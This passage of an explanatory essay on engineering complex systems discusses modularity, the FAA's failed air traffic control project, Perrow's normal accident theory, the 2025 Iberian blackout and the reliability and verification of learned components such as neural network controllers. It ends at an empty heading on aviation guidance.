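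Redistributing complexity could still save work. Suppose effort grows as complexity to the power 1.5, roughly as it did in the experiments with toy molecules. A single job with a complexity of 100 takes 1,000 units of effort. Splitting it into four modules of 20, with another 20 left for integration, makes five jobs of about 89 units each, or 447 in total. The saving depends on being able to join the modules without redesigning them.

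Basnet and Magee's patent study gives some indirect evidence that separate parts make changes cheaper, but it did not measure modularity. Sinha and colleagues did not measure faults or the cost of changes. Neither study shows that modular products fail less often.

Sinha and de Weck point out that a more modular system can also be more complex. Suppose two five-room houses are joined by a door between their central halls, and the other four rooms in each house open only into its hall. Eight of the nine doors are then inside one house or the other. A common index of modularity subtracts from this fraction the share expected by chance, here one half, which gives 0.39. If builders add doors until every room opens into every other room in the same house, 20 of the 21 doors are inside a house and the index rises to 0.45. But with a score of 1 for every room and door, structural complexity triples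 from about 25 to 78, and each house is harder to understand.

### Losses and hidden links

Boundaries between modules can make a system less efficient. Suppose ten flats each need up to 2 kilowatts of heat, but no more than five need it at once. Separate heaters require 20 kilowatts of capacity, while a shared boiler requires only 10. The boiler is cheaper, but if it breaks, all ten flats lose heat.

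Shared resources can also link modules that look separate. In the economy, Simon had to treat consumption as an exception to near-decomposability, because each industry mainly affects a few others but consumers affect nearly all of them. In an engineered system, a power supply, a software library or a technician may link modules in a similar way. If one technician looks after two pumps with separate pipes, a fault in one pump can delay the repair of the other.

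Such links are easy to miss because a diagram usually shows only some kinds of connection. Sinha and colleagues' diagrams recorded physical contact and wiring, so they would show a shared cable but not shared code. Ariane 5's two guidance units shared code, and in 2025 many of Amazon's services shared a database that became unreachable.

### Growing a system in small steps

Managers usually divide a large system into parts, give these to different teams and coordinate the results. In *Making Things Work* (2004), Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist who studies complex systems, argues that this conventional approach fails once the links between parts are so numerous and hidden that no coordinator can keep track of them.

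Bar-Yam's main example is the Advanced Automation System, which the FAA began in 1982 to modernise US air traffic control. By 1994 its estimated cost had tripled to $7.6 billion, and the FAA broke up the project. Bar-Yam says the FAA spent $3 billion to $6 billion and abandoned the project without adopting any improvements. But GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, estimated that the FAA had spent $2.6 billion, and that $1.1 billion of this, about 40%, went on facilities, hardware and software that later projects could use, much like the finished subassemblies that survive when a watch falls apart in Simon's parable.

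Bar-Yam (2003), in *When systems engineering fails*, recommends keeping conventional methods for less complex projects and letting more complex systems evolve. The proposal for air traffic control builds on how controllers already train, with a supervisor who can override the trainee:

1. Engineers install a new workstation beside a conventional one that can override it.
2. Experienced controllers use the pair in light and heavy traffic, by day and night, and in extreme weather.
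3. Managers count near misses to see how well the new workstation performs.
4. If it does better, other controllers adopt it and the old equipment gradually goes out of use.

Several teams would try different designs in different places, so one bad design would do little damage. The main drawback is that the method could require twice as many controllers. Bar-Yam argues that the failed project cost billions anyway, but this argument is weaker if GAO is right that the FAA wasted only $1.5 billion.

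Even when engineers change a system in small steps, a trial can miss a rare flaw. Bar-Yam recognises that a design may spread so quickly that it becomes dominant before it has faced rare conditions. Counting near misses helps because they are more common than collisions, but only if the flaw tends to cause near misses before it causes a collision.

### Large plans that worked

Other accounts attribute the air traffic project's problems to management. GAO's *Advanced Automation System* (1994) cites an overambitious plan, weak oversight of software development and changing requirements. *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, a case study in the *Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge*, uses the project to illustrate what can happen without systems engineering. Bar-Yam replies that although an overloaded chain always breaks at a particular link, the load is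 the real cause.

To support this, *Large scale engineering and evolutionary change* (Bar-Yam, 2002) lists nine abandoned projects, including a tax system and an ambulance dispatch system. However, a list of failures cannot show that central planning fails more often than the alternatives. Bar-Yam says the air traffic project was chosen because it was the largest failure with adequate documentation.

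Central planning has had successes, such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings, but Bar-Yam argues that these were simpler tasks. Apollo mainly had to get one spacecraft to a place and back, whereas air traffic controllers have to keep every pair of aircraft apart, and 100 aircraft form 4,950 pairs.

But air traffic control itself provides a counterexample. *Moving from Complicated to Complex* (Narkus-Kramer, 2019) describes how a division of MITRE, an organisation that advises the US government on engineering, helped design the first automated US air traffic system, which became a world standard in the 1960s. The Boeing 777, which its designers planned in detail with extensive simulation, was also a success. Someone could call these tasks simple too, but unless they measure complexity before a project starts, they can explain away any result.

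Another difference is that the engineers of Apollo and the 777 could test a new machine before anyone depended on it, while the FAA had to replace a system in constant use. Central planners can also work in steps, as when Apollo crews tested their spacecraft in orbit around the Earth and then the Moon before anyone landed. MITRE engineers working on military air operations centres concluded that traditional methods did not scale to such systems, but they proposed new methods to complement the old ones.

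The FAA is now attempting another rapid modernisation. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) found that the agency had no reliable cost estimate or integrated schedule for the work. *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials were considering a smaller role for Peraton, which holds the $1.5 billion contract to integrate the new system. A technology failure later forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights. *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (Terpstra, 2026) describes earlier warnings that the FAA was moving too fast and with too little coordination, though these do not prove that the upgrade caused the failure. Smaller steps might have addressed the concern about speed, but someone would still have had to coordinate them.

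The Internet's history suggests one way to combine the two approaches. Its engineers settled on a few core protocols, relying more on intuition and tinkering than on theory. Other people then added networks and applications piece by piece, and most of these additions could fail without harming the rest. Air traffic controllers have less freedom to experiment because they hand aircraft to one another, so a mistake at one workstation can quickly cause a problem at the next.

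## Accidents caused by interactions, and the dispute over them

Engineers divide systems into modules partly to keep a problem in one part from spreading to the others. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies no safeguard can reliably prevent this, so serious accidents are inevitable however well people run the systems.

### Perrow's two scales

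Perrow rated systems on two scales, one running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling. An assembly line is linear because each station affects the next, and when one stops, everybody can see why the others are idle. Interactions are complex when components affect each other "outside the normal production sequence" (Perrow, quoted in *When accidents are normal*). For example, a leaking pipe might drip onto an electrical cabinet and stop an unrelated pump.

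| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power station |

People at a nuclear power station may have to respond to a problem before they have time to understand it. This is less likely at a university, where there is usually time to sort out confusion, or at a dam, which can fail quickly but whose parts affect one another in ways engineers understand.

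Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and part of the core melted. Perrow called this kind of event a *system accident*. In a system accident, unlike a component-failure accident, the failures interact in ways the designers had not anticipated, according to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*.

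Adding safety devices can create new hazards, because these are also components and can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, because complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders at once. He concluded that some systems of this kind are too dangerous to build.

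### The blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of Spain and Portugal is a useful case because investigators reconstructed much of it second by second. It affected 55 million people, according to Bialek's talk *Iberian blackout* (2026). A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report the March after the blackout.

The main problem was voltage. In an alternating-current grid, voltage depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing reactive power lowers it. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one supplies it, so taking load off a line raises the voltage.

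Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously to hold the voltage steady. Spanish rules instead required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that halved its output also halved the reactive power it absorbed, even if the voltage was already too high.

Half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds, mainly in Spain and Portugal. These swings lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, and Bialek attributes them to faulty controls at a solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, power and voltage swung about once every five seconds, with Iberia swinging in the opposite direction to eastern Europe.

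Spanish and French operators responded by reducing Spain's exports to France, fixing the flow on a direct-current link between the countries, and reconnecting lines inside Spain. The swings died down, but the voltage rose because many lines now carried less power. Operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

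At 12:32 the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network was still below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe. The times and amounts in the table come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
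| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduced their output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar units cut output or disconnected | 208 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Local networks drew more power, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
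| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic equipment cut off customers | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped, and the grid collapsed | |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protective equipment switched off more plants. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of generation. Spain and Portugal together eventually lost 30 GW or more.

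The loss of generation also lowered the grid's frequency. Automatic equipment then disconnected customers, the standard way to restore the balance between supply and demand. But those customers had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines were loaded even more lightly. As Bialek points out, the voltage therefore rose again and more plants switched off. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning.

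### What could have been different

Heterogeneity, interactions and dynamics all contributed to the blackout, but at almost every step a different rule or practice might have helped.

| Step | Source of the difficulty | What could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants absorbed less as their output fell | Heterogeneity: only conventional plants regulated voltage | Rules could have required renewable plants to regulate it too |
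| Damping the swings raised the voltage | Interaction between two control tasks | More plants able to control voltage could have been running |
| Operators could not reconnect shunt reactors in time | Dynamics: the voltage rose faster than people could act | The reactors could have switched automatically |
| Plants disconnected at different voltages, some too early | Heterogeneity of protection settings | Someone could have checked the settings |
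| Cutting off customers raised the voltage | Interaction between frequency and voltage | The emergency plan could have allowed for high voltage |

Portugal is a rough comparison. It requires wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected before 12:33:18, when the Spanish cascade was well under way. But Portugal also had a lower voltage limit, so its rules for renewable plants may not fully explain the difference. Within Spain, solar and wind power was concentrated in the south-west, while the ten conventional plants controlling voltage were mostly in the centre and north, too far away to help much.

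Spanish rules also left hardly any margin between the highest voltage allowed on the network and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. The 400 kV network could run at up to 435 kV for short periods, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected before the voltage reached those limits. When the transformer near Granada switched off, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, according to Gouverneur (2025) in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. The high voltage was on the side connected to the plants, as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains.

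The panel found through simulations that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More *inertia*, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe. The cascade therefore cannot be blamed simply on renewable energy. Several large conventional generators also fell short of their required contribution to voltage control, for which they faced no financial penalty.

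The panel considered the operators' damping measures successful. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, argues that the measures treated only the symptoms, since the swings came back and measurements during them showed almost no damping. EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and warned that operators who switch this quickly can outpace the software that checks the effects.

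Neither side is entirely disinterested. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review. The panel included a member from Spain's grid operator, although experts from unaffected operators led it. In April 2026 Spain's regulator began investigating both the grid operator and power companies.

Some of the sequence may never be explained. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), the panel could not establish why most of the plants that disconnected early had switched off. Part of the difficulty was missing information, because grid operators could not observe most rooftop solar panels.

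### Was it a normal accident?

The blackout matches Perrow's description of how a system accident unfolds. Bialek says its direct cause was "overlooked interactions" between the swings and voltage control. The collapse was complete less than 90 seconds after the first large disconnection. The usual warnings were of little use because none of the swings met the official criteria for a grid incident, according to a section of the panel's final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Even the extreme voltage did not qualify, because it had to stay more than 10% above normal for more than 30 seconds and did so for only 16.

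It fits Perrow's conclusion less well. Spain had struggled with high voltage for years, and engineers understood each step in the sequence, even if nobody had foreseen how the steps would combine. The panel also found the causes very similar to those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe, whose investigators had already recommended better voltage support. Automatic reactors and different rules for solar plants need no new technology. They might have caused new problems, as Perrow would expect, but that is a reason to test them rather than assume they would fail.

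### Organisations that rarely fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked why some dangerous operations have so few accidents. They studied US air traffic control, nuclear aircraft carriers and a nuclear power station, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They concluded that these organisations have few accidents because they treat both safety and performance as top priorities, learn from small errors, keep backups of both equipment and people, and combine central command with local initiative. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. If this combination works generally, it solves Perrow's dilemma for managers.

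In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that the researchers picked systems that are not very complex or tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. The sailor also has the authority only to stop a landing, not to order one.

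They contrast these organisations with the Space Shuttle programme, which had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, though some had backups. At any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that allowed flights despite unresolved problems. Engineers could not determine from advice to put safety first which of those problems should ground the Shuttle and which they could accept.

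The definition of high reliability is loose too. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous operation that is still running would qualify. They prefer to compare accident rates, and say the rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

The Berkeley group still showed that people can run hazardous operations well for long periods. But if Dulac and colleagues are right about why air traffic control is safe, their explanation supports Perrow's scales while weakening his claim that accidents are inevitable. Controllers could avoid tight coupling by spacing aircraft farther apart to create slack.

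### Accidents with nothing broken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the assumption, shared by Perrow and the Berkeley group, that accidents start with something failing. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander when its legs unfolded during the descent and produced a false signal. The programmers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines. The legs and the software each did what their designers intended, and a second copy of the software would have shut off the engines too.

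In Leveson's account, safety is a control problem. Engineers first state the constraints that keep a system safe, such as "the engines stay on until the lander reaches the surface". They then ask which controller enforces each constraint, what information it receives, and whether its model of the system is correct. The controller can be a program, a manager or a government agency. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, whether or not a component breaks.

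This approach also covers slow changes in an organisation. In Walkerton, Canada, contaminated water made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that took over did not have to report contamination to the ministries responsible. Officials could still act, but they no longer received the feedback they needed to know when action was necessary.

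The equipment that cut off customers during the Iberian blackout is another example. It met its requirements, but its designers had planned mainly for power shortages, so it responded to falling frequency regardless of rising voltage.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material or loosen the coupling, and some of these changes make a system simpler. They also don't need to foresee every accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

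The weakness of Leveson's approach is that investigators can find inadequate control behind almost any accident once they know how it ended. The approach is therefore good for finding remedies but poor for predicting which systems will have more accidents. Dulac and colleagues support it mainly with past accidents, and this evidence cannot show whether organisations that use the approach have fewer accidents.

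### Measuring the two scales

Perrow's theory has a similar problem. Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that it does not appear to be falsifiable. However long a system has run safely, a normal accident could still happen. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. For example, the swing against eastern Europe is an outside disturbance if the system is only the Spanish grid, but an interaction between components if the system includes all of Europe's grid.

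An accident can also be "inevitable" at almost any level of risk. If a reactor has one serious accident in 10,000 years on average, a fleet of 400 will have one about every 25 years. If the average is one in a million years, the fleet will have one about every 2,500 years. An accident is inevitable at either rate if the reactors run long enough, but only the first rate would worry most governments.

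A testable version would be that systems higher on both scales have more accidents for the same amount of activity. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted very few tests since Perrow's book came out, and described one. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), a related study of 70 US oil refineries from 1993 to 1997, reported that the resources available to a refinery were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. A relationship that strong would arise by chance about once in a hundred times.

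Wolf's evidence falls short of validating Perrow's theory. Wolf treats scarce resources as a sign of tight coupling, because a plant with little money has little slack. But a refinery short of money may also skimp on maintenance and training, which would cause leaks even in a simple plant. Wolf suggests that managers' budget decisions, as well as the manufacturing process, can create tight coupling. If so, a company can loosen the coupling by spending more, and accidents caused by tight coupling are less inevitable than Perrow thought.

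Complex interactions are harder to measure than coupling. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, notes that critics fault the theory for imprecise definitions and for giving no way to quantify complexity. Engineers can count the links they know about, but the interactions that matter most to Perrow are the ones nobody has noticed. Someone who rates a system after an accident will know about at least one of these and may therefore rate the system as more complex. Perrow's chart put power grids among the tightly coupled but fairly linear systems, though many people would probably rate them as more complex after the Iberian blackout.

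A fair test would therefore have experts rate systems before anyone knows their accident records. It would also need many systems that do similar work, which are easier to find among refineries than among national grids.

### Safer airliners

Airliners are harder to reconcile with Perrow's argument. He rated aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, and they have since gained far more software and electronic controls, yet flying has become safer. The head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), quoted in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*, gave the rate as one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of about 38%.

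The latest figures are more mixed. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. This rate was lower than the 1.42 in 2024 but slightly higher than the five-year average of 1.27. Eight of the accidents were fatal, compared with an average of six, and 394 people on board died, up from 244. However, a single year is weak evidence of a trend. With an average of six fatal accidents, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in four.

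The long fall contradicts the strongest reading of the theory, that complexity and tight coupling make a major accident more probable over time whatever people do to improve safety. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US health agency's website, gives this reading. The fall does not contradict the weaker claim that some accidents will always happen despite safety measures.

The airline safety record also does not show that complexity is harmless. The overall accident rate combines system accidents with those caused by worn parts, bad weather and pilots' mistakes, so system accidents could have become more common while the others became much rarer. Other things also changed, including the warning systems that help aircraft avoid one another. If Downer is right that airliners are safe because manufacturers keep refining one basic design, the record may reflect how slowly that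 design changes.

Learning from accidents is a large part of that explanation, but it could be more thorough. IATA's safety director said in November 2026 that only about half of investigated accidents get a final report (Airways Magazine, *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports*, 2026).

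## What changes when some components are learned

Airliners became safer while their software grew, but people wrote that software and could say what each part was for. Many newer systems also contain *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most are neural networks, which multiply their inputs by stored numbers called weights, add up the results and pass them through simple functions, usually in many layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples.

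### Known by its behaviour

Engineers can read every weight in a neural network and repeat every calculation, but they usually can't translate the weights into a statement about the things they care about. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) gives the example of the requirement "Always detect pedestrians". The network receives only pixels, and no line of code in it defines a pedestrian.

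Engineers also can't check the network against a full list of correct answers. Sculley, Holt and colleagues pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that people need machine learning exactly when they can't write the desired behaviour as ordinary program logic. Developers of large AI models discover what a model can do only after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

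Engineers therefore learn about the component mainly by giving it inputs and counting its mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 test images. By the rule used earlier for failure-free tests, its error rate is at most one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But this holds only if the test images resemble those the detector will process in use. If only 30 of the 3,000 were taken at night, the error rate at night could be almost 10%. If the vehicle drives at night half the time, the detector's overall error rate could be nearly 5%, about fifty times the limit of one in 1,000.

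Ordinary software has the same problem, as Ariane 5 showed. But an engineer could have found the number that was too large for its storage by reading Ariane's code, while reading a network's weights is much less likely to reveal that it was trained on few examples of pedestrians in the dark.

### Statistical parts among exact ones

A learned component adds a new kind of heterogeneity because it outputs estimates, while the components that receive them are often designed to take facts as input. A detector might give a picture a pedestrian score of 0.7, but the braking program requires a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes needlessly more often.

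Suppose the detector checks ten pictures a second and wrongly reports a pedestrian in one picture out of 1,000. A program that brakes at every report will brake needlessly about every 100 seconds. If it waits for three reports in a row and the errors are independent, it will brake needlessly about once in three years of driving. But waiting delays braking by a fifth of a second, and the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a shadow that looks like a person in one picture will probably look like one in the next two.

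The receiving program may also misinterpret the number. Sculley and colleagues warned that learned components often pass on numbers with no record of what they mean. For example, some models output *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, in which 0 stands for a 50% chance. A program that interprets the 0 as a probability will treat a 50% chance as a 0% chance.

Passing on the component's own confidence is useful but has limits. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) gives the example of a vision system that learned from summer pictures and behaves differently when the leaves change colour. It also cites research showing that such models estimate their uncertainty less well on unfamiliar data, which is where other components most need the warning.

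### Training ties inputs together

Suppose the load on a transformer, y, is the sum of the electricity used by two streets:

y = x₁ + x₂

The two streets' use varies equally and has a correlation of 0.8, because people on both turn on their heaters in the same weather. A model trained on both readings learns a weight of 1 for each. Now the company removes the second street's meter and retrains the model. If all the quantities are measured from their averages, the best guess of x₂ from x₁ is 0.8x₁, so the best estimate of the load is

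x₁ + 0.8x₁ = 1.8x₁

The first meter's weight has risen from 1 to 1.8, although nobody changed the meter. The new weight compensates well for the missing data, since the model still captures 64% of the variation in the second street's use. But the weight now represents both streets. If residents of the first street install car chargers that together draw 10 kilowatts, the model will predict an increase of 18 kilowatts.

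Sculley and colleagues called this *entanglement* and summarised it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They applied the rule to inputs, training settings and the choice of data. The rule is an exaggeration in the simplest cases, since removing one meter would leave the other's weight at 1 if the two streets' use were uncorrelated. In real data many inputs are correlated, so training can create links between parts of a system that have no physical connection, and a wiring diagram will not show these links.

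Entanglement also means that improving one part can make the whole system worse. For example, a heating controller trained with a sensor that reads 2 °C too high will learn to allow for the error. If a technician then fixes the sensor without retraining the controller, the room will be 2 °C too warm. The same thing happens when one model learns to correct another's mistakes, because improving the model being corrected makes the correction wrong. Sculley and colleagues warned that a chain of such corrections can make it impossible to improve any single model without making the system worse.

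Replacing one model with a more accurate one can make a system less accurate even when the system takes a majority vote. Suppose three models are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and never on the same ones. The majority is then always right. If a new model replaces one of them and is wrong on only 3% of inputs, but one of the remaining two is also wrong on all of those inputs, the majority will be wrong on that 3%.

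Engineers can limit the damage by controlling who may use a model's output, by keeping a fixed copy of an input until they have tested the new version, and by regularly removing inputs one at a time to find those the model hardly needs. They use much the same methods to keep ordinary modules separate. The 2015 paper drew on Google's experience and did not measure how often entanglement causes failures, so it is better evidence that this happens than that it is common.

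### Outputs that change the next training data

Learned components add to dynamic complexity because engineers retrain them, often on data that the components have influenced. For example, a model might decide which of two types of pump to service each year. Type A fails 20% of the time without service and 2% with it. Type B fails 5% of the time without service and 0.5% with it. The model correctly chooses type A in the first year. That year's records show 2% of type A failing and 5% of type B, so the retrained model chooses type B. In the second year, 20% of type A fail, and in the third the model switches back to type A.

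This is a feedback loop with a delay of one year, and it keeps swinging even though the pumps never change. Sculley and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to a model's choices, or keeping part of the data free of its influence. The company could leave a few randomly chosen pumps of each type unserviced. This would reveal each type's true failure rate but cause some extra breakdowns. It would be cheaper to record which pumps had been serviced and train the model on that too.

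Feedback loops are harder to find when they run through the outside world. For example, two investment firms might each train a model to predict share prices. Each model affects its owner's trades, the trades affect prices, and those prices become training data for the other firm's model. The firms may not know about each other's models.

A learned component can become less accurate as conditions change, even if nobody retrains it. The system's owner also may not control when the component changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a large model run by another company, which may update it without notice. Tests of the old version are then weak evidence about the new one.

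### Right once and right every time

A designer considering a large AI model as a component needs to know how consistent it is as well as how capable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

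The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed only about 86% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Mistakes in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

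These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at easy questions in general. Each family is based on a seed question that at least one of five models got wrong in the spring, so the test is deliberately weighted toward weak points. It also uses single questions, without the tools or checks that a working system might add.

Even so, a success rate of 98% is low for an engineered part. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds independently 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds 67% of the time. At 96% per step, it succeeds 44% of the time. For 99% of such jobs to succeed, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 tries.

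A designer's options depend on how the failures are distributed. Suppose two models both score 98%, but one fails at random on 2% of tries and the other always fails on the same 2% of questions. Asking the first model three times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate to about 0.1%, but doing the same with the second doesn't help. The second model's failures are easier to find in testing, though, and a designer may be able to avoid giving it those questions. The results suggest that the best models have some random failures, since they got something right in every family, but not every time.

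A reliable check that is easy to run is better than a vote. Proof checkers provide this for AI-written proofs, but few physical tasks have an equivalent, and counting the mugs again with the same model is a poor substitute.

### Verifying a network and its machine together

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network will steer a machine safely, instead of testing a sample of cases. They have to analyse the network and the machine together, because whether a command is safe depends on the machine's situation. A hard left turn that is safe on an empty runway could be disastrous beside a building.

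Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the combined system with a rule for each time step:

next state = state + (natural motion + effect of the network's command + disturbance) × time step

A typical proof shows that, from every permitted starting state, the machine eventually reaches its goal and never enters an unsafe state on the way. For each time step, the verifier overestimates the range of states the machine can reach, as described earlier, and checks that this range doesn't overlap the unsafe region.

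Treating the network and machine separately can make this method useless. Let x be a robot's position relative to the centre of its lane, and suppose the network has learned to give the command −x. In each step the robot moves by half the command, so its new position is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it will be between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. But a verifier that uses only the separate ranges of x and the command, both −1 to 1, must allow for both being 1, which gives a new position of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The range it calculates grows by half at every step, although the robot always moves towards the centre.

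One remedy is to keep track of how the command depends on x. Another is to split the range into pieces and analyse each separately. In this example, pieces of width w give a limit of 0.5 + 0.5w after one step:

| Number of pieces | Calculated limit on distance from centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| Exact answer | 0.5 |

Splitting takes a lot of computation when the state contains many values. A drone's position, speed, orientation and rotation take twelve numbers to describe, so cutting each number's range into four gives about 17 million pieces.

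Modern verifiers use both remedies. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that encloses each part of the calculation between two straight lines or flat surfaces, which keeps some of the connection between the state and the command. If the resulting limits are too loose to settle the question, the program splits the region and tries again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

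The same program can prove stability without following the machine step by step. Engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, V, a quantity like energy that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the machine cannot leave a region, and V falls at every step from every state in that region except the goal, the machine must settle at the goal. For the robot, V = x² works because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. For harder systems, engineers can train a second network to serve as V and then verify both networks.

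In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues wrote that the best verifiers still could not handle the size of network and the kind of motion found in autonomous machines. Verifiers that check only the network do scale to large networks, but among methods that check the network and the machine together, the faster ones lose too much precision and the more precise ones become too slow. The researchers' own method tightens the descriptions of the machine and the network together, and they report significant improvements.

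Other researchers reduce the work in different ways. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the usual forward calculation from the starting states with a backward one from states the machine should reach or avoid. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failed proofs to find where the controller needs correcting, then builds in the corrections and verifies the new version.

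Proof is even harder when a system uses cameras or sonar, because engineers would need a mathematical description of how every possible scene turns into an image. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and uses neural networks to interpret sonar. Its engineers verified properties of those networks and parts of the complete control loop, and relied on simulations and live monitoring for the rest. As with any proof, the guarantee fails if the model is wrong, for example because the real current is stronger than the model allows.

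### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers can also make a system safe without proving anything about the network. In the *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha published in 2001, the learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks the machine's state. If the state nears the edge of a region known to be safe, the monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 4 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, and the network could speed the robot up by as much as 1 metre per second every second, the robot might travel 0.4 metres before the next check and then need 4.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake if less than about 4.6 metres remain, which ensures that the robot never hits the wall, whatever the network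 does.

The proof covers the brakes, the monitor and the measured distance. If the distance comes from a learned camera system that fails to detect glass walls, the fallback fails along with the controller, a common-cause failure. Grosvenor and colleagues similarly argue against letting a model judge its own actions, because its judgement would have the same blind spots.

The fallback also needs a safe way to respond, which is easier for a robot that can stop than for an airliner over an ocean. Switching has to follow careful rules too, because alternating between individually stable modes can make the system unstable. A cautious monitor may take over so often that the learned controller offers little benefit.

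### What aviation guidance says

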